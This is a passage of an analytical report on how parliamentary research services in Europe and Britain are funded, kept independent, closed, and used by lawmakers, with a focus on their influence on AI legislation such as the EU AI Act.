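Canada's analysts could tell members that Bill C-27 left "serious harm" undefined, but a member still had to notice the problem, care about it and get an amendment written. A Brazilian consultant who sees the same gap while drafting can immediately suggest a definition to the member. This is a big advantage on a technical subject with few experts in parliament, because fewer busy people have to act on a good idea before it reaches the text.

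The advantage depends on what the member wants. If a rapporteur has decided to remove the risk classes, the consultant will be asked to remove them cleanly, even if the consultant disagrees. Consultants are also not the best judges of the weaknesses in clauses they have just drafted. The Canadian analysts had no stake in the wording of Bill C-27, because government lawyers had written it.

Outsiders can also learn much more from a service that explains bills than from one that drafts them. Anyone can compare the Canadian summary with the bill and see that the summary does not discuss severe risks. When a service drafts a bill, its advice becomes part of someone else's text. If a Brazilian consultant proposed the ban on autonomous weapons, that may be the most consequential thing any of these services did about severe risks, but no public paper would show it.

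## How independent the services are

A Brazilian consultant who drafts a bill works for the politician who asked for it. Most of the European services instead promise some form of independence. POST, for example, calls itself "editorially independent" in its editorial policy. Such a promise is hard to test, because outsiders rarely see a briefing that somebody has stopped or softened. It is easier to find out who has the power to do so, which could be whoever pays for the work, picks the subjects, writes the text, approves publication or can close the service.

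| Service | Who pays | Who picks subjects | Who writes | Who approves publication | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOA | European Parliament | A panel of members | Mostly outside experts | The secretariat, though the panel can hold a study back for review | European Parliament |
| EPRS | European Parliament | Officials, following the Parliament's agenda | Mostly its own staff | Senior officials | European Parliament |
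| POST | UK Parliament, with outside funders for fellows | Its head and authors, with advice from the board | Staff and doctoral fellows | Its head | The two Houses |
| TAB | Bundestag | Rapporteurs from all parliamentary groups | Contracted researchers | The same rapporteurs | Bundestag, by ending the contract |
| OPECST | French parliament | Committees and governing bureaus of both chambers | Deputies and senators | Its members, by vote | Parliament, by changing the law |
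| Rathenau Instituut | Mainly the Dutch government | Its board, though ministries can request work | Its own researchers | The institute | The Dutch government |

For AI, the power to choose subjects matters most to a service's independence, because whoever holds it can prevent a study without having to censor it. At POST, the authors and the head make the final choice, so they could begin a briefing on loss of control of AI without a politician's consent. POST has still published little on frontier AI. When choosing subjects, the authors and the head consider parliamentary business and members' questions, among other factors, and there has been less of both without a government AI bill.

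The Rathenau Instituut's 2023 scan of generative AI warned that the government's policies might not be enough, even though the interior ministry had asked for the scan. This is evidence that depending on the government for most of its money does not make the institute reluctant to criticise ministers.

OPECST is the service closest to party politics, but also the most open about that connection. Deputies and senators sign its reports, so readers know whose judgements they are reading.

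### Who pays POST's fellows

Doctoral students do much of the research and writing for POST's briefings, and outside organisations pay them. POST (2026) offers the Royal Society of Chemistry's fellow a bursary of £8,128.50 for 13 weeks and no salary. POST's *8 PhD Fellowship schemes will be accepting applications in 2020/2021* also listed the British Psychological Society and the national research councils as funders. Other funders include the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, and Midlands Innovation, a group of universities.

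None of these funders is an AI company, but the Nuffield Foundation has a clear stake in AI policy. It founded and partly funds the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and wants mandatory testing of general-purpose systems. Three people from the institute contributed to POST's January 2024 briefing on AI policy.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes the research councils, has a less obvious stake. It funds AI research, so it benefits when politicians think AI deserves public money. It is also POST's partner in the scheme that provides Parliament's research lead for AI. It also has ties to other parliamentary bodies through its interns, whose hosts include House of Commons committees and the research services of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures (UKRI, 2025).

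These connections do not show that a funder influenced a briefing. POST assigns the subjects and warns applicants that they are unlikely to work on their current research topic, so a funder cannot simply pay for a briefing on a subject of its choice. POST would also have had good reason to consult the Ada Lovelace Institute even if Nuffield had never paid for a fellow, because the institute specialises in AI. Still, if a Nuffield fellow writes about AI regulation, POST should mention the connection in the briefing, since few members will know about it.

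The funders have more power over how much POST can publish, because its few permanent researchers could not replace the fellows.

POST has relied on outside money since it was founded. *Josh Hillman on what to look forward to* says that Nuffield was one of the charities that helped establish the office in 1989. It dates Nuffield's support for fellowships to 2014, although another Nuffield Foundation page gives 2011. The Wikipedia article *Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* claims that early donations slightly damaged the office's reputation for independence, and that the two Houses took over all its funding in 2000. Wikipedia is a weak source for the claim about reputation, but outside funding for the fellowships raises the same concern.

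POST has excluded commercial money from at least one scheme. University researchers who applied for its academic fellowships in 2020 could fund them with grants from charities or learned societies, but not with private or industry money, according to LSSI, a social science institute at the University of Leeds. The same rule would make sense for doctoral fellowships if an AI company offered to pay for one.

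### Outside authors and conflicts of interest

Financial ties matter even more at the European Parliament, where outside experts write most of STOA's studies and many of those for committees. Under EU procurement rules, an institution can reject a bidder whose professional interests conflict with the job, and bidders normally sign a declaration about such conflicts. A professor might have to declare advising an AI company, but would not have to declare having argued for strict liability for years, because opinions don't count as conflicts of interest.

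Both experts who wrote the Parliament's recent liability studies had published their views before officials hired them. A stricter declaration of interests would not have made the selection more balanced. Officials could hire authors who disagree with each other, or summarise an author's earlier positions at the front of the study. The usual disclaimer makes the author solely responsible, which protects the Parliament from blame for an opinion but does not help members judge where the opinion comes from.

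### Vetoes and delays

TAB's rapporteurs decide by consensus, so in principle one party can block a subject or hold up a finished report. In its report on 2024 and 2025, TAB presents this rule as a guarantee of agreement across parties. The rule has not limited TAB to harmless subjects, as the Bundestag ordered studies in this period including one on AI and biological weapons and one on military uses of quantum technology. The long delay in 2025 followed an early election and did not result from a veto.

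But there would be little public record of a veto on a proposal. Outsiders can see the twelve subjects that the rapporteurs chose in 2024, but not whether a party rejected others. If one party opposed a study of binding rules for frontier AI, voters might never find out.

Members can also delay a study without a formal veto. In 2023, STOA's pharmaceutical study was offline for more than three weeks after two members, one of them a rapporteur on the pharmaceutical reform, raised questions. An AI study would go through the same secretariat and panel, and a rapporteur on an AI bill would have a similar reason to object to inconvenient findings. This single case does not show how often members have tried to delay AI studies.

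At POST, any contributor named in a draft, including an AI company, can comment on it. Readers of the published briefing can see who the main contributors were, but not what changes they asked for. POST could publish those requests afterwards. This would discourage improper requests, though some experts might give less candid comments.

### Facts that only the companies know

A service can be free of party control and still depend on AI companies for its facts. The companies know how they trained a model, how much electricity the training took and what the model did in their own tests. They decide what to publish, and lawmakers might use that information to regulate them.

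The services have not handled this consistently. TAB acknowledged the gaps when it estimated GPT-3's electricity use, and it warned that outsiders could hardly check many tests of AI and biological weapons. But POST's explainer reported Microsoft's disputed claim about new models without mentioning that the company had invested in OpenAI.

POST cannot solve this problem with its normal method of reviewing the literature and interviewing a few people. It can find a critic of a company's claim that way, but it cannot test a frontier model.

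In Britain, a government institute tests AI models, so Parliament can rely on its results instead of a company's. But the institute is part of the executive, and parliamentary research is partly meant to make members less dependent on what ministers tell them. If ministers claimed that a model was safe, the best evidence against that claim might come from an institute that answers to them.

The House of Lords Library relied heavily on an international scientific report for its paper on autonomous AI. This makes it less dependent on any single company or government, although the scientists also have to use companies' own results where no others exist. A service can at least tell members who ran the test behind each important claim about a model, and whether anyone outside the company has repeated it.

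### The Danish Board of Technology

The American office lost the support of Congress in 1995, and two European institutes later lost their parliaments' support at about the same time as each other. The older, the Danish Board of Technology, began in 1986 and became a permanent institution under a 1995 law.

On 15 November 2011, all the parties in the Folketing, the Danish parliament, agreed to increase a reserve of research money by 300 million kroner, to 986 million. They would pay for the increase partly by ending the Danish Board of Technology's annual grant, according to Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill that carried out the deal. The research minister, Morten Østergaard, introduced the bill on 1 February 2012. Folketinget's *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012) shows that it became law on 18 June, so the year often given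 for the board's closure, 2011, is the year of the deal.

The official reason was therefore money for research. But the government expected to save only about 10 million kroner a year, roughly a thirtieth of the increase in the reserve. The parties could surely have found that sum elsewhere, so they seem to have thought the board was not worth its cost. In *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, Østergaard (2012) gave a second reason, a wish to open up the field the board had covered, but he did not explain who should take over.

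The board disputed the savings from closing it in Teknologirådet's *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lovforslag* (2011). (The letter is dated 2 January 2011 but mentions events from the following November, so the correct year must be 2012.) It wrote that in 2011 alone it had signed EU contracts worth 13 million kroner, more than its annual grant. It argued that funding research by closing the body that helped society use the results was self-defeating. It also asked for an international evaluation before parliament decided, noting that it had requested one in both 2010 and 2011.

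The Danish Board of Technology's good reputation abroad did not save it. In *Danish Board of Technology threatened with closure* (2011), published eight days after the deal, Vetenskap & Allmänhet, a Swedish association for public engagement with science, called the board a pioneer.

The board later gave a political explanation for its loss of support in a profile for EPTA. It wrote that a sharp divide between left and right had, for ten years, reduced cooperation in parliament and with it the demand for independent assessments. Members had asked for far fewer hearings over the previous five years. This is the board's own account, but the fall in requests does suggest that members had less use for it.

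A private foundation took over the Danish board's work on 20 June 2012 and has had to finance it with outside contracts. It promised clear rules to keep its projects independent of whoever paid for them. Such rules can protect a project's findings but not the choice of subjects, because the foundation cannot do studies that nobody wants to pay for. The public grant had allowed the board to start work that no client had ordered. Denmark gave this up ten years before ChatGPT, when an early study of AI risks would have been most useful, though the subject was unfashionable.

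### The Flemish institute

The Flemish Parliament in Belgium founded its technology assessment institute in 2000. Eight of the institute's 16 board members were members of parliament from various parties. In November 2010 the parliament's governing bureau set up a working group of politicians to review the institute and two others. The Green representative walked out in May 2011. According to the institute's profile for EPTA, the representative thought the group was prejudiced and had moved too quickly towards closing institutes.

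The bureau decided on 24 October 2011 to end the institute's activities by 31 December 2012. Its stated reason was that a parliament should not finance research that others can do better. It suggested that a committee of members and scientists, like the one in Catalonia, could continue to give advice, but the parliament dropped this idea within months. In July 2012 the Flemish government decided to move the research to VITO, a technological research organisation, along with a significant part of the budget.

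Some of the researchers could continue their work at VITO, so Flanders kept some of its expertise. But the money now came from the government, which the parliament is supposed to oversee. Members have a harder time getting an independent study of the government's AI policy when the government pays the researchers.

Neither the Danish nor the Flemish parliament cited a particular study as the reason for closing its office. Politicians can close an office because they no longer find it useful, which is harder for its staff to fight than an open attack on their findings. TAB's contract comes up for renewal every five years, so it has a reason to care whether all the parties value its work.

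### Should the services make recommendations?

The best way to keep politicians' trust is in dispute. Bennett lists making no recommendations among the techniques that allow members of any political viewpoint to trust POST's research. If POST recommended a licence for frontier models, members who opposed the licence would have a reason to ignore the rest of the briefing, including the facts. Committees can also cite POST's facts to support their own recommendations, which would be more awkward if POST had already recommended something else.

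The Danish board's letter provides a basis for the opposite argument. The board wrote that ideological and commercial think tanks, along with spin, increasingly dominated advice to politicians, and that Denmark therefore needed an independent body that could also outline solutions people might agree on. On this view, if a service provides only facts, lobbyists will propose what to do about them, and a member who needs an amendment by tomorrow will take it from whoever offers one.

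The House of Lords debate of 8 January 2026 gives this argument some support. Lord Fairfax, with help from the campaign group ControlAI, asked for a ban on superintelligence. The Lords Library had listed emergency plans without evaluating them, and nobody took those up. A recommendation from the library might not have changed this, since a campaigner can talk to a member for weeks, while a library paper is only one of many documents a member receives.

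Services can help members choose without telling them what to do. Some POST briefings end with a table of the main points for members to consider when they develop or judge a policy. TAB goes further and sets out several courses of action with their costs and risks. The Flemish institute set out politicians' options without recommending any. For frontier AI, a service could answer factual questions, such as which existing models a proposed threshold would cover or what a testing rule would cost a small company, even if the answers help one side.

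A list of options is not completely neutral either, because somebody has to decide what belongs on it. Supporters of a moratorium on superintelligence will see its omission as a judgement against them, while critics may say that including it makes a fringe idea respectable. The Lords Library avoided part of this problem because a member had already put a moratorium on the agenda. A service that picks its own subjects would have to defend its choice, ideally by telling readers why it included each option.

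Avoiding recommendations also does not guarantee political support. The Flemish institute deliberately avoided telling politicians what to do, and the American office offered options instead of recommendations, but their legislatures closed both. Their restraint may have helped them win trust, but too few politicians were persuaded that they needed the work.

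## What is known about their influence on lawmakers

A research office can be impartial, prompt and well staffed without changing a single vote. Evidence that lawmakers use such offices' work is scarce, particularly on AI, and it depends on what counts as use. Ouimet, Beaumier and colleagues (2023), in *Use of research evidence in legislatures*, reviewed the existing studies, and Bennett summarises the three main uses they distinguish:

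- **To decide:** a member reads that a computing threshold would miss some dangerous models, and proposes a lower one.
- **To understand:** a member learns how companies train a model, and thinks differently about the subject without taking any immediate action.
- **To justify:** a member who already opposes the threshold quotes the finding in a speech.

Ouimet and colleagues looked for every empirical study in English or French of how legislators use research, whatever its date or country. They found 21, most of them from the United States. The use they found most often was the kind they call symbolic or tactical. Ouimet writes in a 2023 summary of the review, *For what purposes is research evidence used in legislatures?*, that this is unsurprising because legislative work consists largely of adversarial debate.

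Members may learn more from studies than these findings suggest, because researchers can find quotations in speeches but a change of mind usually leaves no record. The American results may not apply in Europe, where parties often decide how their members vote and persuading one member may make no difference. Ouimet and colleagues asked for more research on parliamentary systems.

According to the review, legislators use research more readily if it is short and arrives on time, if they know and trust the provider, and if they have not yet formed an opinion. Recommendations can help too, which counts against POST's rule of never making any. Research is harder to use when the subject is polarised and high-profile, or when the findings are very uncertain.

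Frontier AI is now one of these difficult subjects. Few members are likely to have had firm views on general-purpose models in 2021, so that was probably the best time to inform them. EPRS's first briefing on the AI Act, from November 2021, contained very little about such models.

### What British members said in 2017

The most detailed study of a single parliament is *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (2017), by Kenny, Rose and colleagues. They surveyed 125 members, members' staff and parliamentary officials and interviewed 62, for a total of 157 people, as 30 did both. They also followed two committees and two bills for several months, sat in on meetings and analysed the evidence that outsiders submitted. None of the four cases was about AI.

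Of the 23 MPs who named their regular sources of research, 18 chose the House of Commons Library and only five chose POST. Twenty chose specific outside organisations, such as charities and think tanks. One MP said that members of all parties accept the library's notes as "beyond dispute". Some people in Parliament knew almost nothing about POST.

Eleven of the 12 MPs often used statistics and only three used expert opinion, whereas nearly all the parliamentary officials used expert opinion. This makes it harder to brief MPs on severe risks, because there are few statistics on events that have not happened and much of the evidence is expert judgement. The MPs' preference for statistics may also help explain why a peer in January 2026 quoted an AI executive's percentage for the risk that AI will destroy humanity, since the figure sounds like a statistic even though it is a guess.

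Respondents as a whole ranked the credibility of the source as the most important factor in deciding whether to use research. MPs ranked it third and the credibility of the methods tenth. A service's reputation therefore seems to matter more to MPs than a careful account of a study's methods.

In the interviews, 25 people said they used research to scrutinise the government or inform policy, and 16 used it for background. Ten mentioned using it to support a view, often one they already held, and three mentioned using it to score political points. These answers are more flattering than the findings of the international review, but 14 of the 25 were officials, and politicians may not like to admit that they look for evidence after making up their minds.

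The study has other weaknesses. Only 24 MPs and no peers took the survey. Three of the five authors had worked at POST, and the study was partly meant to inform POST's work. But it included results that were unflattering to POST, which is some reason to trust its findings.

### What citations miss and what they inflate

POST tracks its influence partly by counting citations. From January to July 2025, according to Bennett, 54 parliamentary debates, committee reports and library briefings cited its research. One was a Lords committee report on AI and creative technology companies.

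Bennett considers the figure an underestimate. It counts a debate once even if several members cite POST in it, as three did in a July 2025 debate on generative AI in schools. Members may also use a briefing without mentioning it, or discuss it in a private meeting. POST also gives help that leaves no citation. In the first half of 2025, it helped members, their staff and parliamentary teams to draw on outside expertise more than 200 times.

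But the count may also overstate POST's influence on lawmakers. Bennett's colleagues in the same parliamentary department write the library briefings, so their citations show that researchers find POST useful. Officials do much of the drafting of committee reports. A member who cites POST in a debate may be using it only to justify an existing position. Bennett does not say how many of the 54 were debates, so readers cannot tell how often members themselves cited POST.

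He also counts 112 citations in publications outside Parliament, such as newspapers and scientific journals, but these are even weaker evidence of influence on lawmakers. Scholars cite STOA's work too. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), for example, mentions the 2020 study by Sartor and a co-author as an early EU examination of AI and privacy law, but such a citation is not evidence that any member of the European Parliament read the study.

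Ouimet and colleagues suggest that researchers should make more use of what members say in debates. This would improve on a simple count, but speakers may not say where they got their points. In the Lords debate of 8 January 2026, only one speaker credited the library, and the others who made similar points could have found them elsewhere.

### Who shaped the rules for general-purpose AI

A search found no study that measures what EPRS or STOA contributed to the AI Act, so the only evidence for STOA's claim to a crucial role comes from the Parliament's own texts. Researchers and campaigners have focused more on companies, governments and civil society groups.

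Palaskas's *General-Purpose AI regulation* comes closest to studying this influence. It combines documents, a survey of people involved in the EU AI Act, and interviews with members of the European Parliament, parliamentary staff and others. Its preliminary finding is that the Parliament successfully negotiated the definition of general-purpose AI and the inclusion of new rules on it. Palaskas writes that the Parliament's negotiators drew on contributions from civil society and on earlier resolutions about digital ethics.

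Palaskas does not mention research services in this summary of his findings, but a text this short could easily omit a minor influence. Research may also have reached members indirectly, through the earlier resolutions. For example, Voss cited a STOA study on ethics in his draft for the AIDA committee, so a member who later relied on a resolution could have been using research without knowing its source.

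There is much more evidence on lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate influence, found that 66% of European Parliament members' meetings on the AI Act in 2023 were with corporate interests, as were 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings. The group also obtained a document containing 134 pages of detailed proposed changes to the act, which Meta had sent to EU governments.

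These figures measure access, not influence. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for strict duties on the makers of foundation models, despite intense lobbying by the largest technology companies. An undergraduate thesis from Peking University, 王's *通用人工智能监管决策研究* (2025) ("Research on regulatory decisions about general-purpose AI"), tries to explain why negotiators weakened these duties that December. The author compares official documents, company papers and lobbying records, and attributes much of the change to two European start-ups, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha.

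According to the thesis, the start-ups had close contact with their national governments, provided technical information that lawmakers found credible, and could present themselves as part of Europe's technological independence. An undergraduate thesis is a weak source for a causal claim, but the claim fits the timing, because the French, German and Italian governments came out against binding rules for foundation models a few weeks before the final deal. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) also blames European start-ups and writes that negotiators deleted most of the binding obligations the Parliament had proposed.

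Studies of lobbying are unlikely to reveal much about research services, because a meeting with a company often leaves a public record and reading a briefing does not. Influencing members is also different from influencing the law. EPRS could have helped members reach a well-informed position in June, and governments could still have removed much of that position in the December deal.

Parliamentary researchers had even less opportunity to influence the EU's code of practice, which explains how makers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. The European Parliament had no vote on the text. Kroet (2025) reports that the Commission appointed 13 experts to draft it and that campaign groups accused technology companies of weakening it.

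### A German motion on AI risks

A motion in the Bundestag is a small test of whether members use their own office. On 17 March 2026, Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026) made 11 demands on behalf of the Left party's parliamentary group in the motion *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* ("Taking the social risks of AI applications seriously"). Among other things, they wanted the government to oppose any weakening of the AI Act, keep discriminatory systems out of the federal administration and protect victims of sexual deepfakes.

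The motion does not cite TAB. Its sources include the government's answers to the party's questions, a newspaper article on productivity, the report of a commission on the welfare state and a legal opinion on discrimination. It cites Wikipedia on the Dutch scandal in which authorities wrongly reclaimed benefits from families.

The Left's members had a suitable TAB study available, on deepfakes and gaps in the law, which the office had completed three months earlier. They may have read it, and a party that wants to criticise the government has good reason to quote the government's own answers. They also seem to have been in a hurry. In the preliminary printed version, the demand about AI in sensitive decisions has no verb, so it does not say what the government should do.

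The motion does not discuss biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control. TAB's report on AI and biological weapons came out only that summer, but an earlier report might not have changed this, because the motion was mainly about discrimination, work and the environment. One motion by one party cannot show how often the Bundestag uses TAB.

### Are the services too slow for AI?

Comparing publication dates with political decisions only partly supports the usual complaint that a careful study of AI is out of date before members can read it.

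| Publication | Decision | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| First EPRS briefing on the AI Act, November 2021 | Parliament's position, 14 June 2023 | 19 months before |
| EPRS note on general-purpose AI, 30 March 2023 | The same vote | 11 weeks before |
| Second EPRS briefing, June 2023 | The same vote | After |
| Hacker's liability study, 19 September 2024 | Commission announces withdrawal of the liability directive, 11 February 2025 | Nearly 5 months before |
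| Bertolini's liability study, 24 July 2025 | The same announcement | 5 months after |
| EPRS briefing on the Digital Omnibus, 12 February 2026 | Committee vote, 18 March 2026 | 5 weeks before |

Four of these six publications came out in time, although the earliest was of little help on general-purpose AI. Even publishing before a vote may be too late. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), the Parliament was already debating general-purpose AI heavily in summer 2022, so the EPRS note arrived more than half a year into that debate. The British study likewise found that research was most likely to influence a committee at the start of an inquiry. Some interviewees thought the parties had already drawn their "battle lines" by the time a bill reached its committee stage.

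ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. POST's briefings take three to six months, so one started that day could have been ready between the end of February and the end of May 2023, before the European Parliament's vote. A project as long as TAB's 20-month study of biological weapons would have ended in July 2024, four months after the Parliament approved the final act. The complaint about slowness is therefore fair for the longest studies but not for the rest. Some deadlines are too short for any service, however. According to Silicon Continent's opinion piece *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, the Council was a week from finalising its draft when ChatGPT appeared.

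Several offices now have quicker formats, such as POST's rapid responses and TAB's compact studies, but faster work can be less thorough. TAB went without outside expert reports and policy options to finish its ChatGPT study quickly. That was reasonable for an introduction to a new technology, but it would have been a mistake for the report on biological weapons, where the evidence was contradictory and a hasty summary could have caused alarm or false reassurance.

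Offices also compete with faster sources of advice. *Evidence-based policymaking in the legislatures* (Aula, 2023), a study of Finland, found that party programmes and parties' networks of experts give legislators evidence-based positions at short notice. A peer in the British study said they often needed an answer overnight and knew few academics who could provide one. Even a rapid response is too slow for such requests. Members can ask the parliamentary libraries directly, and if the library has no capacity, POST may arrange a conversation with an outside expert.

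Producing papers faster also does not give members more time to read them. None of the 11 MPs who answered the question in the British survey agreed that they had enough time to find and use research, and others described being "bombarded" with information. Updating a paper that members already know may therefore help them more than publishing another short one. The Commons Library and EPRS regularly update their papers, but POST normally does not.
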